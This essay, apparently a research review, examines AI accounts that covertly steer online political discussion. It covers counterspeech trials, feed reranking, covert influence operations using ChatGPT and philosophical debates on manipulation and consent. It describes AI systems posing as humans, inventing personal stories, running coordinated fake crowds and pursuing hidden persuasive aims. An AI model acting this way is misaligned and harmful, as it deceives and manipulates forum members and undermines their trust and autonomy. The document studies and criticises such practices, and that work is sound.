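AI can answer each hateful post individually. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023) reports what appears to be the first live test of this, in which researchers posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement with tweets that had at least ten views fell by more than 20%. Lower engagement limits how far a hateful post spreads, but it is weak evidence that its author or readers became less hostile.

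A larger experiment had less encouraging results. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, replied to hateful posts on X (formerly Twitter) in June and July 2024. Some users received a reply that Llama 3 had written for their post, others received one of a few stock messages, and a control group received no reply. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of posting hate speech.

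This study is unusually close to covert steering meant to calm people. People operated the accounts, but gave them unisex names and a history of harmless posts about things like sunsets so that they would pass for ordinary users. Recipients had no indication that an AI had written the reply or that it was part of a study.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Increase in toxicity |
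|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | 3.4% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | 3.0% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | 1.9% |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | 9.7% |
| AI-written, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | 4.5% |

The stock warning did best. After statistical adjustment, its recipients posted about one fewer hateful message than the control group over two weeks. Users who received the AI's appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than those who received no reply. The AI's warnings led to more hateful posts than the stock warnings did, and its appeals to empathy led to more toxic language than the stock appeals.

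These results are fragile. Bär and colleagues made 12 comparisons with the control group and six between AI-written and stock replies, so about one would reach statistical significance by chance. Four did, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, only just below the usual threshold. A safer conclusion is that the AI's tailored replies had no clear benefit. This is worrying for an operator who assumes that a more capable writer will calm people more effectively.

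Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognized the AI's writing and felt deceived. They didn't test this, and the experiment had no labelled AI for comparison. Unlike the stock replies, the AI's replies addressed the specific post, so some people may instead have objected to a stranger criticizing what they wrote. Llama 3 is old by now, and a current model might write better replies, but that wouldn't necessarily solve either problem.

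People can also object to the outlook they attribute to an AI. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a disclosed chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." An account that tries to calm discussion by finding merit in everyone's view could easily provoke the same reaction.

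Bystanders may also be a better group to measure than the people who write hateful posts, since many more people read a thread than post in it. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) studies bystanders using a bot called Civilbot, with replies written by GPT-5 in eight styles. A reply that has no effect on its target could still show everyone else that the forum doesn't accept abuse, and trials like Bär and colleagues' would miss that benefit.

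### Changing the feed instead

A platform can try to reduce hostility by changing which posts people see, without adding participants to the discussion. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* with 9,386 consenting American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on all three platforms for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, and they did not know which version of the feed they had.

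The researchers compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternatives. Two moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth favoured posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

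On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues' agreeing chatbot narrowed the gap by more, 5.3 points, but that effect disappeared within about a month, whereas a platform can keep a new feed running indefinitely. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point drop reverses roughly two and a half years of growth.

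The feed that both moved constructive posts up and moved outrage down had an effect of 0.042 SD, and the one with added news had an effect of 0.044 SD. The other three had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Participants' trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no change in empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

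Despite these improvements, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of the feeds that added news or contradicted stereotypes. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds more a day on X. Platform operators would probably tolerate these changes in use.

A platform-wide change could have a larger effect than the experiment found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also didn't change the incentives of the people who write posts. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, politicians and commentators might write more of them. But they might also learn to imitate whatever the algorithm rewards, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be.

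Reordering feeds, which involved no invented people, changed feelings about parties by 0.027 SD, and the stealth chatbot changed opinion about a policy by 0.034 SD. Because the outcomes differ, these figures don't show which method is stronger. Both are averages over everyone assigned to the treatment in something like ordinary use, and both are tiny compared with the effects researchers find when they pay people for their attention.

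Experiments like this no longer require a platform's cooperation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can build their own feeds and moderation tools on open platforms such as Bluesky and test them on people using the platform normally. Researchers can therefore no longer justify planting secret accounts by saying they have no other way to intervene in a real discussion.

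### Reddit after the release of ChatGPT

AI also enters forums when ordinary members use it to write their own comments. To see what this did to political discussion, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They looked at the three months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and used the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes:

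estimated effect = change around 30 November 2022 − change around 30 November 2021

Comments became less hostile and less toxic after the release, but liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. This fits what Walter and others found in one-to-one conversations, that feelings and positions can change separately. An operator trying to calm discussion on r/politics that winter would have concluded that it was succeeding if it had measured only tone.

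The changes were very small in absolute terms. Average political slant moved by 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, and toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues describe the change in slant as enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small change could do this if most comments have nearly the same score, because it would move a comment past many others.

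They propose that AI-assisted comments tend to shift toward the views of the comment they reply to. AI help makes a liberal's reply more liberal when it answers another liberal and more moderate when it answers a conservative. The first effect was stronger, so polarization rose overall. The increase was concentrated among people who rarely commented, whose writing had also changed most in ways that suggest AI use. Even comments that appeared to be human-written became less hostile, which might mean that people adapted to a more polite forum.

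All of this depends on guessing which comments involved AI. Wang and colleagues used a detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote a text, and counted the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted. The average score across the whole sample was only 28.6%, although about three quarters of the period covered was before ChatGPT existed, so the detector evidently mistook a great deal of human writing for AI. The researchers hope that such errors average out over millions of comments, but the errors won't average out if the detector consistently misjudges a particular style, such as long and formal replies.

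The measure of slant also has a weakness. It scores comments by their use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". Comments can therefore seem to become more partisan when the news leads people to discuss different subjects, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

The bigger obstacle is that ChatGPT was released once, to everyone at the same time. The comparison with the previous year is valid only if, without ChatGPT, the forum would have changed in the same way in both winters. But only the second winter followed midterm elections. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates, including one just before the real date, and found no similar polarization, which makes the elections a less likely explanation. These tests can't rule out another change in December 2022 itself, such as stricter moderation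 or a different mix of news.

The researchers also caution that they measured what people wrote, not what they believed. Their data end three months after the release, when few people had much practice with chatbots and the models were far weaker than today's. The study can't establish that AI caused either change, and it doesn't test covert accounts run by the same operator.

### Covert campaigns and suspicion

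Real covert campaigns are the only cases in which operators hide everything and answer to no ethics board. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian operators who used ChatGPT in such campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough that officials publicly denied them.

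The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments, the part of the operation most like a hidden account in a forum thread, seem to have attracted little attention. The more successful parts relied on older methods such as forgery, front organizations and fake bylines.

Such reports describe how far material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The public also knows only about the campaigns that someone has caught, which may be the clumsier ones. These operators weren't trying to calm anyone, and anger may spread more easily than compromise.

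In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. People in Kalla and colleagues' experiment also noticed much subtler steering. Those with the stealth chatbot were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that it was biased (0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each), although they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the study.

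In the counterspeech trials, few people seem to have objected. Only three of Munger's 242 subjects replied accusing an account of being a bot. When Bär and colleagues explained their experiment at the end, 15 of roughly 2,700 users asked to be left out of the data. These numbers are weak evidence that users didn't mind, because people can suspect a bot without saying so, and many users may never have seen the explanation.

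None of these trials shows how suspected bots affect trust within a forum. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can switch to another one, but someone who suspects bots in a forum has to decide which members to doubt. Some of the members they doubt will be human, like the students in Chakraborty and colleagues' threads without an AI. Researchers could help measure this effect by extending Stray and colleagues' question about trust in people in general to the forum's other members, and asking it both while the AI accounts were active and after revealing them.

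## Arguments about manipulation, deception and consent

Long before language models could pass for forum members, the Harvard law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) proposed in *Conspiracy Theories* that government agents and their allies enter the chat rooms, social networks and even physical meetings of extremist groups to raise doubts about the theories circulating there. They called this, their main proposal, "cognitive infiltration". They wanted to weaken theories that are false and harmful, such as the belief that American officials took part in the attacks of September 11, 2001.

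Sunstein and Vermeule thought that most believers in conspiracy theories had too few sources of information and trusted mainly each other, not that they were mentally ill or simply irrational. When believers talk among themselves, they become more extreme and the doubters leave. Official denials don't help much because believers treat them as part of the plot, so the disagreement has to come from inside the group. In a footnote, they recommend starting by affirming the group's other beliefs, or at least its members' competence and character. The account in the immigration thread does much the same when it concedes a point to each camp.

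Under the proposal, agents could work openly or covertly. Open agents would disclose their employer, as Arabic-speaking State Department officials had done on radical Islamist websites, with some success. Covert agents would take part anonymously or under false names. Sunstein and Vermeule expected covert agents to achieve more, because committed believers might dismiss an open official from the start. But they admitted that if covert agents were discovered, belief in the theory could harden, and groups might then suspect any genuine member who expressed doubts. They considered both approaches potentially useful.

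They also thought discovery could help, since suspicion would make it harder for conspiratorial groups to recruit and organize. That may be reasonable for a dangerous group, but in a forum that someone is trying to calm, distrust among members is part of the problem. Their argument also depends on the targeted theories being demonstrably false. People in the immigration thread mostly disagree about what to do, so an operator who moves them toward the middle can't claim to be correcting an error.

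### The critics of infiltration

Sunstein and Vermeule assume a well-motivated government that acts only when doing so improves social welfare, which they call a standard assumption in policy analysis. Coady (2018) replies in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories* that liberal thought starts from the opposite assumption, that governments can't be trusted to put the public interest before their own, especially when they act in secret. One of Coady's examples is COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that infiltrated and disrupted civil rights and anti-war groups under every president from Eisenhower to Nixon. The public learned of it because activists burgled FBI offices and stole the documents.

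Coady also considers the plan self-defeating, because officials would be conspiring to persuade people that officials don't conspire. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that open societies rarely keep government secrets for long. If so, the targets would probably find out, and would then correctly believe in one more government conspiracy. A defender could answer that the secret only needs to last until the group has weakened. But exposure could still make people who had never visited the group trust the government less. Publishing the idea was enough to provoke the 9/11 theorist David Ray Griffin, who, according to First Things' *How to Feed a Government Conspiracy Theory*, was so outraged that he wrote a book attacking it.

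Coady overstates the proposal by quoting the article as saying that officials "should" participate anonymously. The article says that they "would" do so in one of the proposal's two versions. Sunstein later presented infiltration as one of several possible responses and said that it must comply with domestic law. Coady doubts that it could comply, because American statutes prohibit covert government propaganda.

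*Is Infiltration of "Extremist Groups" Justified?* (2010) says that everyone should find infiltration appalling. Posner, in *Conspiracy Theories & Other Dangerous Ideas by Cass Sunstein*, is much friendlier to Sunstein but wonders whether infiltration can work, since conspiracy theories seem to satisfy a deeper need than the desire for truth. Some political anger may satisfy a similar need, which good arguments from a covert AI account wouldn't meet.

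### Three accounts and several definitions

Critics often call covert steering manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Three invented cases from the immigration thread help to show where the definitions differ:

- The arguer is a hidden AI that posts only true, relevant arguments about asylum and says nothing about itself.
- The nurse is a hidden AI that claims to work in a hospital and to have waited four years for an asylum decision.
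- The crowd is fifty accounts, all run by one operator, that praise the same proposal.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The nurse and the crowd fit this definition because the operator exploits the trust that people normally have good reason to place in personal experience and widespread agreement. The arguer is harder to classify because readers know that someone is trying to convince them and can check the facts, but don't know who is doing it or why. If the arguer exploits no weakness, it probably isn't manipulative by this definition.

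Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) covers several related views that are less favorable to the arguer. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. An account that seems to express sincere opinions, but has instructions to bring everyone to a compromise, does this.

Alan Strudler's criterion is easier to test. He holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. By this criterion, hiding the aim is more suspect than hiding the AI, because only hiding the aim made a clear difference in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. An influence that doesn't meet the criterion could still be manipulative for another reason.

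Other definitions concern what manipulation does to reasoning. If manipulation must literally bypass reason, it includes things like subliminal messages but none of the three cases. On Massimo Renzo's less demanding definition, manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond properly to the reasons they have. Noggle and others describe manipulation as trickery that gives people a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, or too much interest in something that matters little. The nurse and the crowd both supply false evidence, so both are manipulative on Renzo's view and on Noggle's.

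An AI that argues with true facts could still trick people if it selects those facts unfairly. Walter's chatbot, for instance, gave each side only the true figure that suited its aim of reducing polarization.

Manipulation can also work through pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, even when nobody is fooled. Some members of the thread might see through the crowd's arguments and keep their views on asylum, but stay quiet because they don't want to be the only ones objecting. Noggle's more recent theory, that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, covers this case too, because giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is a mistake.

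### A test that ignores intentions

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes calling an AI's statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's belief further from the one they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, the person has seen all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think about it. The statement is manipulative if it does the same to a choice. Researchers could approximate this test by giving people the information and the time, although Tarsney concedes that this would take far too much work to do at scale.

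In the earlier example of fabricated contact, 30% of opponents would compromise, but the reader's initial estimate was 10%. Ten invented moderates raised that estimate to 55%, which is further from the truth, so the accounts were deceptive. Three moderates raised it only to 31%, which is closer to the truth, so they pass the test on this question even though all three were invented.

The accounts might even pass the test on whether they are real people, because a reader in semi-ideal conditions has only public information, and a careful operator leaves no public trace of who runs the accounts. Tarsney's practical proposals would close this gap by requiring AI-generated content to identify the model that wrote it and include the prompt and the full, unedited output. Readers of the immigration thread would then know that an AI wrote the comments and could see their aim in the prompt.

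| Definition | Arguer | Nurse | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence that exploits weaknesses (Susser and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden intentions (Belohrad) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if its selection misleads | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Tarsney's test, applied to the policy question | Not if readers end up better informed | Depends on where readers end up | Depends on where readers end up |

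The philosophers didn't discuss these three cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. The definitions largely agree about the crowd and differ mainly over true arguments from a hidden source and lies that happen to leave people better informed.

Several of the definitions also require someone to intend the manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the trickery view fits cases where people use AI as a tool for manipulation, but fits poorly when a system manipulates without anyone planning it. Suppose an operator tells a model to calm the thread, and the model invents the nurse because personal stories get replies. Michael Klenk's view, also in the survey, handles this case better. He thinks people manipulate when they try to influence others without caring whether their method gives those others good reasons. By that standard, an operator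 who deployed a system with EvoCorps' reward, which has no term for truth, would be manipulating people even if every message happened to be accurate.

### Deception without manipulation

A covert AI account can deceive people without manipulating them. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) distinguishes misleading content from false beliefs about what an AI system is. The account's posts may contain nothing misleading, but readers still think they are talking to a person. Eventually someone will ask whether the account is a bot, and it will have to admit it, dodge the question or lie.

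According to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), deception always circumvents rational decision-making, so the process of persuasion harms people whatever the outcome. "Always" seems too strong, because a reader who carefully checks a covert AI's figures on asylum and accepts them has decided rationally about asylum. But the reader can't decide rationally whether to spend an evening arguing with a program, because they don't know that they are talking to one.

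Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. Noggle's example is an interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb. On a common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. Even then, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work. The same condition applies to using covert AI in a forum, where a labelled AI, a moderator or a change to the feed might work. Unlike the terrorist, the forum's members have also done nothing to forfeit honest treatment.

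### Reasons for secrecy

The case for covert steering is weak unless its benefits are large. A defender can argue that political hostility damages families and institutions, and that even a tiny average improvement would be valuable across millions of people. But nobody has measured how hidden accounts that try to calm discussion affect a real forum, and the nearest evidence suggests small effects. The relevant benefit is only what secrecy adds beyond an open method, which may be close to nothing.

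A defender of covert participation might cite an emergency. Suppose a false rumour spreads on a town's forum that asylum seekers have attacked a child, and a crowd is gathering outside their hostel. Many people would excuse a hidden account that slowed the escalation. But people who have to decide within an hour whether to believe a correction need a source they can trust, such as the police or a moderator they know. Even if the emergency justified secrecy that night, it wouldn't justify running the account for the rest of the year.

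Another argument for covert participation is that hiding the source of a claim lets people judge it on its merits. Academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers for this reason. But in blind review, everyone knows the names are hidden and has agreed to it. A forum could do the same by announcing that it will hide all usernames in a difficult thread. Secrecy also removes information that readers may need. The truth of a statistic doesn't depend on who posts it, but readers may want to know who chose it and what that person left out.

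Defenders of covert participation can reply that some people would reject a sound argument merely because it was labeled as AI-written, and that this is a bias. For some people it would be, but others may just want to spend their time talking with humans. An operator who hides the AI overrides that preference while claiming to correct a bias.

Pseudonyms are a better precedent, because forum members already hide who they are and few people consider this deceitful. But people who use a pseudonym usually hide only their name, not whether they are a person, and other members expect each person to have one voice in the discussion. The crowd plainly violates that expectation. The arguer violates it less, and if a paid lobbyist may post under a pseudonym, it is hard to explain why a single hidden AI with honest arguments is much worse. The best answer is probably scale, because one operator could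 put the arguer in every thread on the site, while a lobbyist can take part in only a few in an evening.

Some supporters of covert participation point out that hostile bots are already present. If malicious accounts are stirring up a thread about immigration, refusing to use hidden accounts might let them dominate it. But a hidden defensive bot deceives the same people that the hostile accounts deceive. Schroeder and colleagues instead propose labelled defensive bots that act only on verified attacks. One reply is that verification often fails, because the best hostile accounts go undetected. This may justify hidden accounts that only watch for coordinated attacks and report them. It is a weaker reason for hidden accounts that argue, because every faction can describe its own bots as defensive.

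The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common and often valuable, for instance in romance, and that they don't deprive people of choice. Shlomo Cohen makes a similar point about the small manoeuvres that put awkward people at ease. These arguments could be used to defend a covert account that calms a discussion as a tactful friend might at dinner, but the dinner guests know the friend and can tell them to stop. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which explains the difference well. Strangers in a thread have accepted tact from each other, but they haven't accepted it from someone operating a covert account.

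### Deciding what other people should hear

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people get or use information, without asking them, in order to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman named and defended the practice in 1991. In his main example, a judge may decide, without consulting the jurors, to keep them from hearing about a defendant's past crimes because they might give that information too much weight.

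In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such interference is sometimes justified because people are overconfident and won't accept help they don't think they need. But Ahlstrom-Vij would allow it only if there is good evidence that the people affected will end up with better beliefs, or at least no worse ones, and if the reasons for improving their beliefs don't conflict with other important reasons, such as moral ones.

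The arguer might meet the first condition if it selects facts fairly. The nurse and the crowd would have trouble meeting it, since an operator would need to know that nobody ended up like the reader who believes 55%. The court differs from all three in that its rules of evidence are public, both sides' lawyers can dispute a ruling, and a higher court can overturn it. Also, the judge removes information but doesn't plant false testimony.

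It is doubtful that running a calming account counts as epistemic paternalism, because the aim is agreement or warmth, and people can become friendlier without becoming better informed. One could argue that hostility makes people reason badly, so reducing it would indirectly improve their beliefs. But Braghieri and colleagues found that warmth did little to increase people's trust in their opponents' knowledge, which is some evidence against this.

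Tarsney rejects paternalism by AI for the more general reason that somebody has to decide which beliefs are rational and which outcomes are good. The system will promote the views of its developers or regulators when these judgements are controversial, and Tarsney thinks paternalism is usually unnecessary when they aren't. Immigration policy is clearly one of the controversial cases.

### The publicity test

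Kant's version of the publicity test, in an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person who does it couldn't publicly announce the principle behind it. If announcing a plan would defeat it by making everyone resist, he reasons, the plan must threaten them unjustly. Kant used the test only to rule plans out, because a sufficiently powerful ruler can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. A platform with no serious rivals is in a somewhat similar position.

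In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks that everyone be able to know the basic principles of their society and know that others accept them too. This condition applies to principles and institutions, not to every action taken under them, so it is compatible with a public rule that permits some hidden acts.

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a democracy may keep something secret if it has publicly decided to do so. Unmarked police cars are a familiar example. Drivers know that the cars exist and can argue about whether they should, but they don't know which cars they are. Similarly, a forum could post a notice saying that some of its accounts are AIs that try to calm arguments, and that it won't reveal which.

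Such a notice would affect the three cases very differently. The arguer could probably continue much as before, since readers could still check its arguments. The nurse's story would lose some of its force, and so would every true story on the forum, because a real nurse who had waited four years for a decision would have to persuade readers that she existed.

A notice that the forum may be running up to fifty accounts would remove most of the crowd's influence. If sixty accounts praised the asylum proposal, members could be sure of only ten real supporters. They could be no surer if all sixty were real, so the notice would also hide genuine agreement.

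The notice would have to state the aim as well as the presence of AI. Drivers can look up the laws that unmarked police cars enforce, but "some accounts are AI" doesn't tell members whether those accounts are meant to encourage calmer language or win votes for a particular asylum policy. Members would also have to see the notice. A sentence deep in the terms of service might be legally sufficient, but it wouldn't give them a real chance to object. With a prominent notice that names the aim, hidden instances of the arguer can plausibly pass the test.

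However, when AI accounts pass as human, members who read the notice may start to suspect each other, as Chakraborty and colleagues' students did. A forum seems to have little reason to accept that suspicion if a labelled account could post the same arguments. A study that needs unlabelled accounts to answer its research question has a better reason to use them than a permanent service does.

### Three kinds of consent

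Individual consent gives the operator the clearest permission, because each person agrees for themselves and can later withdraw, but it is nearly impossible to get from everyone in a public thread. If a hundred people take part and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.6%. At 99% each, it is about 37%. The operator can't easily exclude those who refuse, because everyone reads the same comments, and many readers never post. Individual consent is therefore realistic mainly in a separate section that people choose to enter.

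Community consent lets a group decide for all its members, but people who lose the vote have to accept the result or leave. That is tolerable for many forum rules, such as a ban on links, but deception is more serious, and a bare majority seems too little to permit it. Members should at least hear about the decision in advance and be able to reverse it.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree to something if asked under suitable conditions. *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* uses it to defend some covert work by intelligence agencies. Criminals may accept that society needs punishment although they don't want to be punished themselves. Likewise, the targets of an intelligence agency might accept its practices if they didn't know who would benefit from them and who would bear the burden.

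Someone who didn't know which side of the immigration debate they were on might well accept a calmer forum. That doesn't mean they would accept this method of calming it, or an operator whose identity they didn't know, since they might turn out to be on the side the operator wanted to quieten. Hypothetical consent is also most useful when people can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient. Forum members can be asked, and if the operator doesn't ask because they might refuse, their hypothetical consent does little to justify the intervention.

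### Who could authorize steering

A platform has the technical power to authorize AI accounts, and its users have accepted its terms of service, but those general terms are a poor basis for adding fake people to a discussion. Inventing participants goes further than reordering feeds, which platforms already do without asking anyone, although a defender could say that a few calming accounts are no more intrusive. The platform also earns money from its users' attention, so it might define a healthy discussion as one that keeps people on the site. It can reasonably introduce AI participants if they are labelled and operate under published rules.

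Moderators know the forum better and answer more directly to its members. They can post the proposed rule, read the objections and stop the experiment the same day. But most are unelected volunteers, and they may have strong views on immigration themselves. They also have no authority outside the forum. For one community, they are probably the best available authority, provided members vote on the rule and someone other than the operator can inspect the accounts.

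A legislature has a democratic mandate that companies and volunteer teams lack, but it is also a party to many of the disputes it would be trying to calm. A governing majority facing an angry thread about its own asylum policy has an interest in milder criticism, and Coady's objection to trusting well-meaning governments fully applies. A legislature is better placed to limit covert steering, and to require records that courts and auditors can check, than to order such steering.

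A citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who hear evidence and make recommendations, has less to gain because its members don't face re-election. They could question both the operator and objectors. The assembly could usefully decide which aims are acceptable, for example allowing efforts to reduce insults but not to build support for a particular asylum policy. But the forum's members didn't choose the assembly, and many of them may live in other countries. Its approval would be good evidence that informed citizens find the policy reasonable, but the forum's members would still have to agree to it.

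## Whether consensus is a good thing to steer toward

Suppose the operator of the immigration account discloses everything. A label marks the account as an AI, a pinned notice names the moderators who run it, and the forum's members have voted to let it in. In its first comment, the account says its job is to bring the two camps closer together. It no longer deceives anyone, but members could still ask whether bringing the camps closer together is worth doing.

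### What polarization costs

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, criticize much of the research on polarization, but they also summarize the case against polarization itself. Hostile parties cooperate less, so legislation stalls. When few voters will switch sides, politicians gain more by rousing their own supporters than by persuading anyone else, and those supporters may not punish a leader who breaks democratic rules. In the worst case, each camp stops believing that the other will keep holding free and fair elections, which gives it a motive to break the rules first.

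These are serious harms, but it is less clear that warmer feelings would prevent them. Kreiss and McGregor cite studies that question whether affective polarization leads people to support undemocratic acts, including one in which reducing polarization left antidemocratic attitudes unchanged. The megastudy of 25 treatments also supports this doubt. An operator who is mainly worried about elections should therefore measure trust in elections rather than assume that a calmer thread will restore it. Polarization also has a benefit, since parties with clearly different programmes give voters a real choice.

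### Agreement through reasons and agreement through strategy

Tessler and colleagues named their mediating AI after Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished two ways of getting people to act together. In communicative action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people try to reach an understanding by making claims that others are free to accept or reject. Speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right in the circumstances and that they mean it, and they commit themselves to giving reasons if asked. In strategic action, people try to influence others to get a result they already want.

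Threats and promises are the clearest examples of strategy. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that they work through desires and fears only accidentally connected to the goal. If the moderators threatened to close the immigration thread unless both camps endorsed the six-month deadline for asylum decisions, the camps might endorse it. Their endorsement would show that they want the thread to stay open, but not what they think of the deadline.

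Agreement reached through reasons has an authority that agreement produced by strategy lacks. People have some grounds for thinking the proposal is good, because it has survived their objections, and each of them is still acting on their own judgement. When strategy produces the agreement, it shows mainly that the strategy worked, and the same strategy might have worked for a different proposal. Costello and colleagues' chatbot, for instance, could move people toward conspiracy theories about as well as away from them.

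Habermas also described a hidden form of strategic speech, in which speakers let others wrongly believe that they are seeking mutual understanding. A covert account with a fixed aim does this. The pinned notice would remove the false belief, but the account could still be strategic. One test is whether it could ever concede the argument. Walter's chatbot couldn't, because it had to argue for the midpoint however good someone's reasons were for rejecting it. EvoCorps' reward also doesn't depend on whether people had good reasons to become less extreme. An account that sought understanding would have to be able to report that the two camps disagree for good reasons and should probably go on disagreeing.

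Critics of the distinction point out that people can act strategically for unselfish ends. Most commentators also think Habermas failed to prove that strategic speech depends on communicative speech, though some of them still find the distinction useful. Strategy can also be legitimate. Habermas accepts it in markets, where everyone knows the others are pursuing their own goals, and he accepts compromise where people lack shared reasons. The two camps could fairly trade faster asylum decisions for faster removals, as long as both understand that they have made a deal. It would be misleading to announce afterwards that the forum now shared a conviction.

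### Conflict and dissent

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks even an honest consensus is the wrong ideal. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, quote her as saying that to "aim at a universal rational consensus" is the real threat to democracy. She thinks nobody can remove conflict from politics, and that appeals to rationality can conceal the use of force. People who lose a vote can campaign to reverse it, but they look unreasonable if everyone describes the result as what any reasonable person would accept.

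Mouffe wants enemies to become adversaries, who fight each other's policies but accept that the other side has a right to hold its position. She would presumably welcome an AI account that persuaded members to stop demanding that their opponents be banned, but see much less value in one that moved the camps' average positions from 2 and 6 to 3 and 5. She also accepts that democracy needs some agreement on basic principles, provided people can keep arguing about what those principles mean.

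Another theorist, Iris Marion Young, worries that when consensus is the goal, appeals to the common good tend to favour the powerful, because weaker groups are expected to set aside their grievances, and often the personal stories through which they express them. An asylum seeker who has waited four years for a decision may write about it angrily, while someone else calmly recommends deporting her. A system that scores only tone would rate her comment as the worse one. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) reports a related objection, that the word "toxicity" has no agreed definition and can be used to avoid hard debates about democratic governance.

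In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people learn the basis of their own opinions only when someone disputes them, and that a suppressed opinion may be true or partly true. An AI account that steers a discussion toward consensus can suppress disagreement without deleting anything, since dissenters may keep quiet once everyone else seems to agree.

The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, fears that chatbots will have this effect without anyone intending it. They tend toward conventional wisdom because they produce the most likely answer given their training data. He compares them to the few American broadcasters of the 1950s and 1960s, who gave the country a shared picture of events but marginalized dissenting voices. But this is an analogy in an opinion column, and Hewitt and colleagues found that ordinary conversations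 with chatbots left the gap between the parties unchanged. The worry applies better to a chatbot instructed to find the middle ground.

### When the sides are unequal

Attempts to reduce polarization usually ask both sides to move, or to think better of each other. Kreiss and McGregor object that this treats unequal sides as equally at fault. A group demanding equal rights and a group defending its privileges may give the same answers on a feeling thermometer, which doesn't measure what either group wants. Movements for equality often increase polarization because they threaten people who benefit from the existing order. Both parties generally upheld authoritarian white rule in the South during much of the less polarized American past that researchers sometimes compare with the present.

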